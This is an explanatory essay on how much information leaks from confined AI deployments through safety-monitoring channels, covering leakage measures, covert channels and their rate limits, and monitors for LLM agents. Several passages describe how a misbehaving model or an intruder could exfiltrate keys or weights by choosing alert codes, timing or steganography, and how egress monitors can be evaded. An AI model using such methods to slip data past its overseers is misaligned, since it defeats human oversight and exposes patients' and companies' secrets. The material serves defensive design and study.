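# How much information must leave a confined AI system for safety monitoring

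## What an oversight channel is and how its leakage is measured

A confined deployment is an AI system set up so that information can leave it only through a few defined routes. A hospital may want this to keep patients' records inside, a company to protect its trade secrets, and a model's developer to protect the weights, the billions of numbers that training produced and that anyone who copied them could run. Safety monitoring conflicts with these goals because somebody outside has to find out when a user is getting help with a cyberattack or when the model itself misbehaves. The oversight channel is the route by which that evidence leaves, and the overseer is the party that receives it, such as the model's provider, an auditor, or perhaps an inspector under a treaty.

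Suppose a model runs on a sealed server in a hospital. Every hour, on the hour, a monitoring program on the same server reads the past hour's conversations and sends the overseer one of eight codes. The codes stand for findings such as "nothing to report", suspected malware, and suspected work on a dangerous pathogen. No prompts, names or free text leave the building. Whether such a short message is harmless depends on who chooses the code, what the secret is, and how often the message is sent.

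### Disclosure and exfiltration

Disclosure can happen even when the monitoring program is honest and everything works as designed, because the overseer still learns something about the people inside. If the overseer knows that only one doctor was on shift between 3 and 4 a.m., a malware code at 4 a.m. effectively identifies that doctor as the suspect.

Exfiltration needs a dishonest sender, such as an intruder who controls the server and picks codes to spell out a message. With eight codes to choose from, each one can carry three bits, so at one code an hour a 128-bit encryption key leaves in 43 hours. A misbehaving model could try the same thing without touching the monitoring program, by writing text that triggers the codes it chooses. Anyone who can see the alerts can receive the message, not just the overseer.

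Random noise in the output protects against disclosure, because the defender wrote the program and knows how its output depends on the secrets. In exfiltration, a dishonest sender can leave the noise out, so the defender can count only on limits the sender can't change: the length of the list, the fixed sending time, and any noise that a separate, trusted component adds.

In computer security, a covert channel passes information through something not meant to carry it, such as the timing of messages. Butler Lampson coined the term in 1973. A side channel leaks information that nobody is trying to send. *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage* (Issa, Wagner and Kamath, 2018) gives the example of remote logins over SSH, which sends each keystroke as its own packet. The time between two keystrokes depends on which keys they are, so an eavesdropper who times the packets can cut the search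 for a password by a factor of at least 250.

Steganography hides a message inside data that looks ordinary, for instance in a model's choice between synonyms. Nobody has a good general limit on how much a language model could hide this way. The UK AI Security Institute's research agenda, *Information Theory and Cryptography*, lists this as an open problem, along with whether paraphrasing the text would provably reduce the amount hidden. Restricting the model's output to a list of eight codes avoids the problem, because each code can carry at most three bits under any scheme.

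A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a hardware-isolated part of a processor whose memory the machine's operator cannot read. Attestation is how the hardware proves which software an enclave is running. The chip computes a fingerprint of the loaded code and signs it, and a remote user or overseer compares it with the fingerprint of code they have reviewed. Together, the enclave and attestation can assure both sides that the agreed monitoring program is running, but not that it leaks little, so its leakage has to be measured separately.

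### Mutual information and channel capacity

Every measure below starts from the same table of probabilities p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the output Y is y when the secret X is x. If, for each output y, this probability is the same for every x, the output gives no information about the secret.

Claude Shannon's information theory, from the 1940s, measures uncertainty about X by its entropy:

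H(X) = Σ_x p(x) log₂(1/p(x))

This comes to n bits when X is equally likely to be any of 2ⁿ values. Mutual information is the average amount by which seeing Y lowers the uncertainty:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Mutual information depends on how likely each secret was to begin with. Channel capacity removes that dependence by taking the largest mutual information over all possible distributions of X. It is also the highest rate at which any sender can reliably transmit information through the channel, so it is the natural measure when the sender is trying to leak information.

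Millen's *Covert Channel Capacity* (1987) applied the idea to computer security. Millen treated a whole machine as a noisy channel from one user to another, and noted that a Trojan horse inside the machine can choose its inputs to push the flow towards capacity, much as a communications engineer does with a good code. In his example, three users can flip a machine's only switch. One user sends, one watches the switch, and the third interferes by flipping it too. If the watcher knows what the third user did, the sender can convey one bit each time the watcher looks. If the third user's number of flips is equally likely to be even or odd, and the watcher knows nothing about them, the capacity is zero. Noise therefore reduces capacity only when the people at the two ends neither know it nor control it.

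Millen also distinguished bits per trial from bits per second. The hospital's alert carries at most 3 bits per trial, which is 72 bits a day and less than a thousandth of a bit per second. US military evaluators stated the covert-channel rates they would tolerate in bits per second, but for a short secret the total number of bits leaked matters more than the rate.

### Why average bits can mislead

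Mutual information is an average, so it can be low even when the secret is at serious risk. *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow* (Smith, 2009) shows this with two small programs that handle a secret, random 128-bit key. The first prints the whole key if the key's last three bits are all zero, and otherwise prints the number 1. The second always prints only the last 17 bits of the key.

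| Program | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the key in one try | Min-entropy leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prints the whole key one time in eight | 16.2 bits | 1 in 8 | 125 bits |
| Always prints the last 17 bits | 17 bits | 1 in 2¹¹¹ | 17 bits |

By mutual information the program that gives the key away one time in eight is slightly the safer of the two. (For a key of 8k bits, Smith gets k + 0.169 bits against k + 1, and guessing chances of 1/8 against 1/2^(7k−1).)

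The capacity of a noisy channel does not determine how much the channel helps an adversary guess a secret. *Quantitative Notions of Leakage for One-try Attacks* (Braun, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2009) gives two three-input channels with capacities of 1/3 and 2/3 of a bit, both of which double an adversary's chance of guessing a uniformly random input. Issa and colleagues explain that capacity counts the messages a receiver can reconstruct reliably, but an adversary who only wants better odds doesn't need reliability. They also prove that no fixed multiple of mutual information is a safe upper limit on guessing risk. For example, if noise flips a uniformly random bit 45% of the time, the output shares only 0.007 bits of mutual information with the input, but it raises the chance of a correct guess from 50% to 55%. Measured as the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between those chances,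 the leakage is 0.14 bits, about nineteen times the mutual information.

### Min-entropy leakage

Smith's alternative starts from the guess itself. The vulnerability of a secret is the chance of guessing it in one try, which for a sensible adversary is the probability of its likeliest value. Researchers also call it Bayes vulnerability. Before and after the adversary sees the output, it is:

V(X) = max_x p(x)

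V(X|Y) = Σ_y max_x p(x) p(y|x)

Min-entropy leakage is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the observation raises that chance:

L = log₂ [ V(X|Y) / V(X) ]

It still depends on the prior, meaning what the adversary believed beforehand, and a defender rarely knows that. The worst case over all priors turns out to have a simple form:

L_max = log₂ Σ_y max_x p(y|x)

To prove this, we replace every p(x) in the sum for V(X|Y) with the largest one, which then factors out and cancels against V(X), leaving the sum above. Braun and colleagues show that the uniform prior, where every secret is equally likely, reaches this value.

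Each term in the sum is a probability, so it is at most 1. The sum therefore cannot exceed the number of possible outputs, and the leakage cannot exceed log₂ of that number. Designers of oversight channels can rely on this limit whatever the program does internally and whoever wrote it. The worst-case leakage is also an upper limit on Shannon capacity.

The hospital's alert has eight possible values, so it leaks at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits and multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 8. How bad that is depends on where the chance started:

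- A 128-bit key goes from one chance in 2¹²⁸ to at best one in 2¹²⁵, which is still hopeless.
- The identity of one patient among a million goes from one in a million to at best eight in a million.
- A secret with only eight equally likely values goes from 12.5% to certainty.

The 3-bit limit holds only if the overseer sees nothing but the code. If the program could also choose which second of the hour to send it, there would be 8 × 3,600 distinguishable outputs and the limit would rise to 14.8 bits, most of it from the timing. Silence also counts as an output, and so does the length of a message if it can vary. A free-text alert of 1,000 characters from a 64-character alphabet has a limit of 6,000 bits, though a sender who wanted the text to look ordinary could send much less.

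The other condition is that the factor of 8 is an average over alerts. Suppose one code fires for only one particular patient among the million. When it fires, the overseer knows for certain who the patient is. This barely changes the average because it happens so rarely. With that code and one other, the chance of a correct guess rises from one in a million to two in a million. Issa and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer accepts an event that reveals everything if it is rare enough, but the patient might not accept it.

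### Partial guesses and other secrets

An adversary may not want the exact secret. A rough location may do, or one password out of a thousand, or a correct guess within ten tries. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, handle these cases with a gain function g(w, x), a number between 0 and 1 for how much the adversary gains from guess w when the secret is really x. Vulnerability becomes the best expected gain:

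V_g(X) = max_w Σ_x p(x) g(w, x)

The g-leakage is again log₂ of a ratio, here the best expected gain after seeing the output divided by the best expected gain before seeing it. Min-entropy leakage is the special case where g is 1 for an exactly correct guess and 0 otherwise.

For every prior and every gain function of this kind, the g-leakage is at most L_max, so we don't need to check each possible adversary goal separately. Researchers call this result the Miracle Theorem. The proof is the argument already given. For each output y, we replace p(y|x) with its largest value over x and pull it out of the sum, which leaves the best expected gain without any observation. So the eight-value alert multiplies an adversary's expected gain by at most 8, whatever the adversary's goal.

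The limit also covers secrets that the monitoring program never reads but that correlate with what it does read, such as a patient's diagnosis when the program sees only the questions typed into a chat window. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) gives an exact formula for this indirect leakage, which never exceeds the same worst case. Issa and colleagues prove that the limit stays the same even if the adversary decides what to guess only after seeing the output.

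A ratio doesn't show how much an adversary's chance of guessing correctly rises in absolute terms. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, by Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, gives the example of a thousand users with random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals one user's password, picked at random. For an adversary who wants the entire list, the chance rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰, which is negligible. For an adversary content with any one account, it rises from about one in a thousand to certainty. Both count as 10 bits. A limit in bits therefore needs to be stated together with the chance of a correct guess beforehand. Issa and colleagues show that ℓ bits can raise the chance of any correct guess by at most 1 − 2^(−ℓ) in absolute terms. For 3 bits that is 87.5 percentage points, the jump from 12.5% to certainty in the list above.

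### Repeated alerts

Leakage adds up over independent uses. A hundred independent eight-value alerts can leak at most 300 bits, and a year of hourly ones about 26,000 bits, or 3.3 kilobytes. That is enough for every important password in the hospital, but at 3 bits an hour, leaking the weights of a model with 100 billion parameters at 8 bits each would take about 30 million years. An overseer who wants to protect both needs a leakage budget, a fixed total that the channel may release over a stated period. The smallest secret worth protecting determines that total.

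When an overseer can choose each question in light of the last answer, the total leakage depends on the kind of question as well as the number. Smith compares two yes-or-no tests on a secret number. "Is it exactly 4,071?" and "is it 4,071 or more?" each leak at most 1 bit. But the answers to k exact questions can distinguish only k + 1 possibilities, while the answers to k well-chosen comparisons can distinguish 2ᵏ. A limit of 1 bit per answer is correct for both kinds, but it is far too high for a long series of exact questions.

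Mestel proved that in a deterministic system with a finite number of internal states, total leakage grows either logarithmically with the number of steps or in proportion to it, and that an efficient algorithm can decide which. He considers logarithmic growth safe and proportional growth dangerous. The result does not cover systems that use randomness, so it excludes most language models, but it could well apply to a rule-based alert program.

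Issa and colleagues show that, in general, a monitoring program's leakage can't be measured by running the program many times. Unless there is a known lower limit on the probability of the rarest secret, no finite number of samples is enough, because a secret that hasn't yet appeared may be the one that produces a revealing output. They conclude that designers should build systems simple enough to analyse on paper. A fixed list of codes is an extreme example, since analysing it only requires counting the codes.

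### Differential privacy

Differential privacy comes at the problem from the individual's side. Take a set of people's data D, and a second set D′ that differs only by the addition or removal of one person. A randomised program M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

With δ = 0 and a small ε, any output is almost as likely whether or not a given person's data is included, so nobody can conclude much about that person from it. The δ allows for rare failures. Steinke (2022) suggests an ε around 1 and a δ of a millionth or less as rough values in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*. The definition is now standard enough that Near, Darais and colleagues (2025) wrote a guide for the US standards agency NIST on judging claims made under it, *Guidelines for Evaluating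 Differential Privacy Guarantees*.

Exact totals can reveal information about individuals. In an example from Steinke, an employer receives a running count of staff in cancer treatment. If the count goes up by one on the day a new employee starts, that suggests the new employee is in treatment. The usual remedy is to add noise. If one person can change a count by at most 1, adding a random amount from a Laplace distribution (a sharply peaked, symmetric bell shape) of scale 1/ε makes the released count ε-private.

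Repeated releases weaken the guarantee by an amount that designers can calculate, which is much of the definition's appeal. If k programs are private with parameters ε₁ to ε_k and use independent noise, releasing all their outputs is private with parameter ε₁ + … + ε_k. The proof multiplies the k probability ratios together. Designers can therefore divide a total ε among releases, which Steinke describes as privacy budgeting. Frequent reports use up this budget quickly. An hourly alert with ε = 0.1 uses 2.4 in a day and 876 in a year, by which time the guarantee is worthless. No better rule is possible for pure ε-privacy, but the worst case behind it requires all k noise values to fall on the same side, which happens with probability 2⁻ᵏ. Allowing a small δ lets a designer ignore such unlikely cases and prove that the total ε grows more slowly.

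Leakage in bits and ε connect directly when there is a single secret. Suppose that changing the secret from any value to any other changes the probability of each output by a factor of at most e^ε. Fix one reference value x₀. Then for every output y,

max_x p(y|x) ≤ e^ε · p(y|x₀)

Sum over all y. The probabilities on the right add up to 1, so the sum inside the worst-case formula is at most e^ε, and the leakage is at most

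log₂(e^ε) = ε / ln 2 ≈ 1.44ε bits

An ε of 1 multiplies the chance of a correct guess by at most 2.72. The eight-value alert's limit of 3 bits corresponds to an ε of about 2.1. ε-privacy limits this factor for each output as well as on average, so a code sent for only one patient would violate it.

The limit of 1.44ε bits applies to a single record, not a whole database. With 10,000 patients and ε = 1 per patient, changing one record at a time gives a limit of about 14,400 bits for all the records together. *Information-Theoretic Approaches to Differential Privacy* (2022) also cautions that ordinary differential privacy does not by itself keep average or worst-case leakage low. The ε/ln 2 limit in that paper holds under a stronger condition called information privacy.

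The δ also needs care, because a small δ can accompany a large min-entropy leakage. A program that prints a 128-bit key with probability one in a million, and otherwise prints nothing, satisfies the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 10⁻⁶, but its min-entropy leakage is 108 bits. Both figures are correct, since the program raises the chance of guessing the key from 2⁻¹²⁸ to about one in a million, which is still a small probability but a very large increase.

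### What detection needs

So far the counting has been about harm, and a channel that sends nothing would win every comparison. Its usefulness has a limit too, and an equally simple one. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, applies a classical result from statistics to safety monitors. Let P₀ be the distribution of what the monitor sees in good cases and P₁ the distribution in bad ones. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in probability that they give to any one set of observations:

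TV = max over sets S of [ P₀(S) − P₁(S) ]

It is 0 when good and bad cases look identical and 1 when they never look alike. A monitor's balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the bad cases it flags and the good cases it passes. For every monitor,

balanced accuracy ≤ 1/2 + TV/2

If A is the set of observations the monitor approves, its balanced accuracy is 1/2 + [P₀(A) − P₁(A)]/2. By definition, P₀(A) − P₁(A) cannot exceed TV, so balanced accuracy is at most 1/2 + TV/2. That maximum is 90% when TV = 0.8 and falls to 50%, the same as random guessing, when TV = 0, however intelligent the monitor is.

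Narrowing the channel can never raise TV, because an overseer with the full transcript could compute the short message and apply any rule that uses it. Adding noise can't raise TV either and may lower it further. In reports about groups of users, the noise that protects an innocent person also protects a guilty one.

But narrowing the channel need not lower TV. The likelihood-ratio test, which reaches the ceiling on balanced accuracy, checks whether an observation is more probable under P₀ or under P₁ and outputs a single bit. If the test runs inside the sealed server, sending out that bit gives the overseer exactly the same balanced accuracy as the whole transcript would. In principle, this can nearly eliminate the tension between confinement and oversight, but someone has to know the right test before the server is sealed.

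In practice, monitors can fall well short of this ceiling. Xu built a test in which an assistant answers a request for a personal detail, and in the bad cases the answer belongs to a different customer. When the leaked value was plainly of the wrong type, such as a blood group instead of an address, TV was 1 and a 20-line script scored 100%, but nine language models acting as monitors averaged 60.9%. In a follow-up, telling the models what to look for raised the mean from 58.9% to 83.8%. The models ranged from Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4, well behind the best systems of late 2026. Their scores are therefore a poor guide to what a monitor could do now, though the ceiling applies to any model.

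Some misbehaviour leaves no mark in a single transcript. When the leaked value was a perfectly plausible address, TV was 0, so every model necessarily performed at chance. Rerunning the request with the other customer's data changed and comparing the two answers raised accuracy to 90.0%, while asking the models only to imagine the second run left it at 50.4%. No amount of bandwidth could have given an outside overseer the evidence from a second run, but a program inside can make that run and still send out only one bit.

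Monitors that compare only a field chosen in advance can miss leaks elsewhere in the response. When Xu's monitors compared only the field the user had asked for, they caught 99.7% of leaks in that field but 1.4% of leaks elsewhere. When they compared the whole response, they caught 90.4% of the leaks elsewhere but also flagged 75.7% of clean traffic, because two honest answers to the same question rarely match word for word.

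Balanced accuracy also overstates a monitor's performance when misuse is rare. A monitor might catch 90% of bad conversations and flag 10% of innocent ones (its false-positive rate). In a million conversations with 100 bad ones, it would catch 90 and flag about 100,000 innocent ones. If each flag lets the overseer open a transcript, nearly all of the disclosure comes from the transcripts, because the alert itself discloses only one to three bits.

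## Military computers and the leak rates judged tolerable

Security engineers first faced this problem on shared computers, which ran programs belonging to different people. At first they looked for ways to stop every leak, but within about a dozen years the US military was publishing the leak rates it would tolerate.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on private data. The service might do its job badly, or it might pass the data to the program's owner. Bad work shows up as wrong answers, but a leak usually leaves no evidence. Lampson wanted a way to run any program without it leaking data, even if it was written to do so.

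Lampson listed the leak routes he could think of. The service can write the data into a file that the service's owner reads later. It can open and close a file in a pattern while another program keeps testing whether the file is free. It can alternate between heavy computing and heavy disk use, so that a second program can detect the machine speeding up and slowing down. It can also hide data in its bill, which the owner has to receive. Lampson estimated that restricting the form of the bill would cut that leak to "a few bits or tens of bits".

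Like a bill, the hospital's alert is a legitimate message that has to leave. Lampson's remedy was masking, in which the customer, not the service, decides what goes into the channel. For a bill, the vendor can publish a price formula, the customer or a trusted intermediary can work out the amount, and the vendor can refuse the job if the amount looks wrong. An attested monitoring program could act as the intermediary for an alert, because both sides have reviewed its rules.

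In principle, masking can also block leaks through the machine's speed. The operating system would hold the service to a pattern of activity chosen by the customer, by slowing it down or adding pointless disk accesses. Lampson expected this to be inefficient, and for customers who could accept some leakage he suggested limiting the channel's capacity instead. Adding a little noise would not close the channel, because with suitable coding a message can get through as long as the service has any effect on the machine.

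Lipner's 1975 reply, *A Comment on the Confinement Problem*, proposed giving each program a virtual clock that depends only on its own activity, so that it can't tell how busy the rest of the machine is. The weakness is that users also have clocks outside the machine. Purdue University's lecture slides, *Nondeducibility, Confinement & Covert Channels*, summarise Lipner's conclusion that closing these channels reduces performance unreasonably and may be impossible where programs share hardware. The remaining option was to reduce the rate at which the channels leak information.

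One channel in the Multics operating system worked through demand for the processor. To close it, according to the website Multicians, the scheduler would have had to reserve time slots for the higher security levels and leave the processor idle whenever those slots went unused.

### The Orange Book's thresholds

The US Department of Defense (1985) issued its *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book, for judging computers that held classified data. Many were multilevel systems, where a program cleared for secret material ("High") shares a machine with one that isn't ("Low"), and no information may pass from High to Low. The chapter *A Guideline on Covert Channels* sets three thresholds for leak rates.

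| Maximum rate of the channel | Judgement | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Over 100 bits per second | High; calling the system "secure" seems inappropriate | Many terminals ran at about this speed |
| Under 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Slow channels sit deep in a system's design, and reducing them can cost a great deal |
| Over 1 bit in 10 seconds | The system should be able to audit its use, wherever possible | Auditing need not slow the system, and it lets administrators detect a serious leak and respond |

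None of these reasons involves the length of the secret. In *20 Years of Covert Channel Modeling and Analysis*, Millen traces the figure of 100 bits per second to the ASR-33 teletype and says that shared hardware makes some channels of thousands of bits per second nearly unavoidable. He also stresses that the thresholds were guidelines, not requirements. In a longer guide to covert channels published in 1993 and reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Rainbow Books*, the National Computer Security Center concedes that no specific policy justifies the values of 1 and 0.1 bits per second. NIST now keeps the Orange Book for historical purposes only.

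Auditing was also a weak safeguard. According to the 1993 guide, the rules required systems to be capable of auditing, but nobody had to turn it on. Even a complete audit trail can't show what information left, because the sender can encrypt it first.

### Calculating bits per second

To apply the thresholds, evaluators had to work out a channel's capacity per second. Millen's 1987 method gave bits per trial, which isn't enough when one symbol takes longer to send than another. In 1989 he published a method for that case.

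Suppose High can make a reply to Low take either one second or two. Let N(t) be the number of different messages that take exactly t seconds. Every message ends in a one-second or a two-second reply, so

N(t) = N(t − 1) + N(t − 2)

For large t, N(t) grows in proportion to xᵗ, where x ≈ 1.618 is the solution to 1 = 1/x + 1/x². The number of bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible messages, so the capacity is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.69 bits per second. A sender who used both replies equally often would send one bit every 1.5 seconds on average, or about 0.67 bits per second. To reach full capacity, the sender must use the quick reply for about 62% of replies.

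The 1993 guide applies the method to a real system, Secure Xenix on an IBM PS/2. The operating system kept a table of files in use, with limited room. High fills the table to send a 1 and leaves room to send a 0, and Low tries to open a file to see which it is. The time per bit depends on the previous bit:

- a 1 after a 1 takes 18.0 milliseconds;
- a 0 after a 1 takes 18.4;
- a 0 after a 0 takes 18.2;
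- a 1 after a 0 takes 30.0, because High has to fill the table again.

Counting messages as before, but separately for each state of the table, gives

(1 − x^(−18)) · (1 − x^(−18.2)) = x^(−48.4)

where 48.4 is the time to switch from 1 to 0 and back. The solution is x ≈ 1.0336 per millisecond, which is 47.6 bits per second. That is under the "high" mark but nearly 50 times the acceptable rate, and a 128-bit key would be gone in under three seconds.

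The guide recommends adding a delay to the failed attempt to open a file, since honest programs rarely fill the table. With a one-second delay, the average of the four times is 521 milliseconds, which suggests a leak of 1.9 bits per second. Solving the equation with the new times gives 4.2 bits per second, because the sender can transmit mostly zeros, at 18 milliseconds each, and let the position of an occasional 1 carry the information. A defender who worked from the average would therefore underestimate the leak by more than half.

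Random noise can reduce leaks with less loss of performance than delay. Many systems numbered their running programs in sequence, so Low could start two programs and check for a gap between their numbers to see whether High had started one in between. The guide estimates that this channel carries 10 to 500 bits per second and says that random numbering can make it negligible with almost no loss of performance. "Fuzzy time", which randomly distorts the clock that programs read, slowed a VAX computer by 5 to 6%. Both kinds of noise come from the operating system, which the sender doesn't control. Other users' activity can also reduce a channel's leak rate by up to about 75%, but the guide tells evaluators to ignore it because it might not be there when the leak happens.

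### Acknowledgements and the Pump

Multilevel systems must also let data flow from Low to High, for instance when an unclassified sensor feeds a classified database. Low needs an acknowledgement that each message arrived, or a crash could lose data without anyone noticing. Kang and Moskowitz point out in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* that these acknowledgements make the link reliable but can also make it insecure. High can send bits to Low by acknowledging some messages quickly and others slowly, which is the two-speed reply channel described above.

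Their device, built for the US Naval Research Laboratory, sits between the two sides:

1. Low sends a message to the Pump, with the address of its destination in High.
2. The Pump stores the message in a buffer and, after a random delay, acknowledges it to Low.
3. The Pump passes the message on to High.
4. High acknowledges it to the Pump, which then deletes its copy.

Low never sees High's acknowledgements, but the random delay depends on them because the Pump bases it on a moving average of High's recent response times. This matches Low's sending speed to what High can handle, so the link loses little performance. It also leaves a small channel open, because High can shift the average by responding slowly for long enough. Kang and Moskowitz describe the Pump as limiting the channel's capacity rather than closing it. The Pump became a standard remedy for this kind of leak, according to *Characterizing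 the Efficacy of the NRL Network Pump*.

A sealed AI server has the same problem if the overseer sends new detection rules into it and wants confirmation that they arrived.

Noise works much less well when it disrupts the legitimate work too. Moskowitz and Kang (1994), in *Covert Channels*, analyse a database in which Low's update goes through only if every user with a copy agrees. High can send a 1 by refusing and a 0 by agreeing. To blur the signal, the system can make everyone refuse at random with probability p. With 15 users, their formulas give these results:

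| Chance that each user refuses | Leak per attempt | Average attempts for an honest update |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 4.9 |
| 30% | 0.005 bits | 211 |

At 30%, the noise makes the leak about 190 times smaller but legitimate work 211 times slower, so it does not reduce the leak per completed update.

### Short secrets

Capacity measures the rate a channel can sustain in the long run, so a channel with zero capacity can still leak a short secret. Moskowitz and Kang illustrate this with a noiseless channel that gets slower with use. The first bit takes one tick of the clock, the second takes two, the third takes four, and each later bit takes twice as long as the one before. Sending n bits takes 2ⁿ − 1 ticks, so the rate and the capacity tend to zero, but the first four bits still arrive without error in 15 ticks. If a tick is one second, a 20-bit secret takes 12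 days, while a 128-bit key would take far longer than the age of the universe. A channel that delivers 100 bits in its first tick and only noise afterwards also has zero capacity.

They therefore proposed a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity. It specifies how many bits a leaked message may contain (n), in how much time it may leak (τ), and with what accuracy (ρ per cent). An operator might decide, for example, that no 10-bit message may get out within a week at better than 60% accuracy. They left the choice of numbers to whoever knows the secrets. *A Survey and Taxonomy Aimed at the Detection and Measurement of Covert Channels* later made a similar distinction between systems that a small, fixed leak compromises and those that only a high continuous rate compromises.

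A confined AI deployment may hold both sorts of secret. The times below are how long it would take to leak a 256-bit encryption key and a one-terabyte file, which could be a large model's weights.

| Rate | 256-bit key | 1-terabyte file |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bits per second | 2.6 seconds | 2,500 years |
| 1 bit per second | 4 minutes 16 seconds | 254,000 years |
| 1 bit in 10 seconds | 43 minutes | 2.5 million years |
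| 3 bits per hour (the hospital's alert) | 3.6 days | 304 million years |

The weights would be safe even at the leak rate the Orange Book called high, but a 256-bit key would leak in about four minutes at the rate it accepted. To keep the full key from leaking within a year, the channel would have to stay below about 0.000008 bits per second, over 100,000 times slower than the accepted rate.

The 1993 guide takes the same view and gives two examples. One system processes up to 10,000 satellite images of crops, each about two million bits, and leaks 10,000 bits per second. About 18 images an hour could leak at that rate, less than 0.2% of the collection, and the guide calls the threat negligible. Another system generates 64-bit keys that last for an eight-hour session. A leak of 0.1 bits per second would reveal a key in under 11 minutes, and the guide suggests a limit of 0.002 bits per second.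 The two tolerable rates differ by a factor of five million, so no single threshold could have suited both systems.

Slow channels would not matter much if nobody used them, and they are awkward to exploit. An attacker has to plant one program to find and encode the data and another to receive it, without either setting off an alarm. Millen recalls that the question of whether anyone had really done this went unanswered for years, until Bob Morris said at a workshop that someone had.

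### The same argument for language models

In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) returns to Lampson's bill and considers a billing program so complicated that the customer can't inspect it or run it herself, and can check only whether the amount looks plausible. Masking is then impossible, but the leak still can't exceed the channel's capacity times the number of messages. Schroeder de Witt argues that customers of language-model agents are in this position, because nobody can write down everything such an agent should do and certify that it does.

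He also claims that this limit is a poor measure of harm. An ordinary program has no reason to leak the most damaging part of a record, but a capable agent can work out which fact would do the most damage. If the receiver can work that out too, the two don't need to use any of the channel to agree on what the message is about, and a single bit is enough to reveal whether a patient has a particular diagnosis.

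This is consistent with the earlier result that one bit can at most double an adversary's expected gain, because that result assumes that gains lie between 0 and 1 and so excludes adversaries who lose by acting on a wrong guess. For example, a blackmailer might gain 1 by threatening a patient who has the diagnosis and lose 1 by threatening anyone else. If one patient in 1,000 has it, he does best to threaten nobody, and gains nothing. With one reliable bit per patient, he can threaten only the patients who have it, and gain 1 from each.

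Schroeder de Witt lists three conditions, any one of which would let a limit on leakage support a conclusion about harm: the sender is not strategic, the two parties can't settle on the same damaging fact, or the capacity is below the entropy of the most damaging fact. The last condition is very hard to meet for yes-or-no facts. A diagnosis found in one patient in 1,000 has only 0.011 bits of entropy, and the hospital's alert can carry 3 bits. The hospital therefore has to rely on the sender not being strategic. A simple, reviewed monitoring program isn't strategic, but a model that can choose which alerts to trigger might be.

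The argument is purely theoretical and is strongest when the harm depends on one fact. Schroeder de Witt accepts that ordinary capacity limits still work for model weights or a long client list, where the damage depends on leaking many bits.

### A bit allowance for AI agents

In *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*, Metere (2026) presents a system that tries to enforce such a limit on agents that send messages. Metere assumes that an attacker controls what the agent tries to send, perhaps through a web page with hidden instructions, but does not control the monitor. All outgoing text passes through a fixed series of stages. The early stages strip invisible characters, replace look-alike letters and put data fields into a standard order. The later stages standardise the choice of synonyms, have another language model rephrase the message,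 and change when it is sent.

Each destination also has an allowance of covert bits that refills at a set rate. A scanner estimates how many bits a message could be hiding, and the monitor deducts that number from the allowance. For a block of n random-looking characters in base64 encoding, the estimate is 6n bits, so a 256-bit key, which takes 43 characters, leads to a deduction of 258 bits. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages. This builds auditing into the Orange Book's rate limit. However, an attacker who can receive messages at several permitted destinations gets several allowances, and the monitor may deduct little or nothing for bits hidden in ordinary-looking prose, because the scanner can miss them.

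To find out what still gets through, Metere wrote 15 encoders that hide bits in text, images and sound, along with decoders to read them back. He ran the encoded messages through the monitor and calculated the mutual information between the hidden bits and the bits the decoders recovered. Chance matches in a limited sample make this figure too high, so he applied the standard Miller–Madow correction, which for single bits subtracts about 0.72/N, where N is the number of bits tested. The corrected figure was zero for every channel that the monitor could destroy. One channel, the average brightness of each image, stayed open at a low rate because the monitor can't remove it without ruining the picture.

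A zero here means that one decoder could not read one encoder's message. Capacity is the maximum over all encoders and decoders, so tests like these can only put a lower limit on it. Metere's threat model also lets the attacker study the monitor and invent a new encoding, which could rely on meaning. The rephrasing stage is supposed to preserve a message's meaning, so an agent can send a bit through it by choosing which of two true facts to mention. Metere concedes that one bit can always leak, because the agent can choose whether to send anything at all. At one such choice an hour, the agent could leak 8,760 bits a year, enough for 34 keys of 256 bits each.

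The test could also fail to detect very weak channels. With 1,000 test bits, the correction is about 0.0007 bits, so a channel carrying a ten-thousandth of a bit per message would be indistinguishable from a closed one. An agent sending 10,000 messages a day could still leak about one bit a day through it.

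## Apple's Private Cloud Compute and telemetry from a fixed list

Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) is a confined deployment that handles AI tasks too hard for a user's Apple phone or computer, such as summarising an email. The device sends the request to a PCC server, which Apple calls a node. The node must decrypt the request before a model can work on it, but Apple aims to prevent anyone outside the node, including its own engineers, from reading it. Apple both operates and oversees PCC, and it can learn about misuse only through a channel it deliberately narrowed.

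### What Apple's own staff can't see

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the 2024 post that introduced the design, sets out five requirements, all of which affect monitoring. Processing must be stateless, so a node uses a person's data only to answer the request and keeps none afterwards, even in logs or for debugging. Staff get no privileged access to a running node. It has no remote shell or debugging tools, and nobody can load extra software onto it, even during an outage. Technical measures must enforce these guarantees, and collecting metrics and error logs must not undermine them.

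The remaining two requirements are that an attacker who controls one node must not be able to steer a chosen person's requests to it, and that outside researchers must be able to check what software the nodes run. To meet the first, requests pass through another company's relay, which hides the sender's internet address, and carry a credential that doesn't identify the user. To meet the second, Apple publishes the software of every production node, and devices send data only to nodes that can attest to running published software.

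With Private Cloud Compute, Apple has no past conversations to read, no account name attached to a request, and no way to watch new requests arrive. It therefore has to decide what evidence it wants before misuse happens, whereas a conventional AI provider that suspects a customer of misuse can look up the account and read its past conversations.

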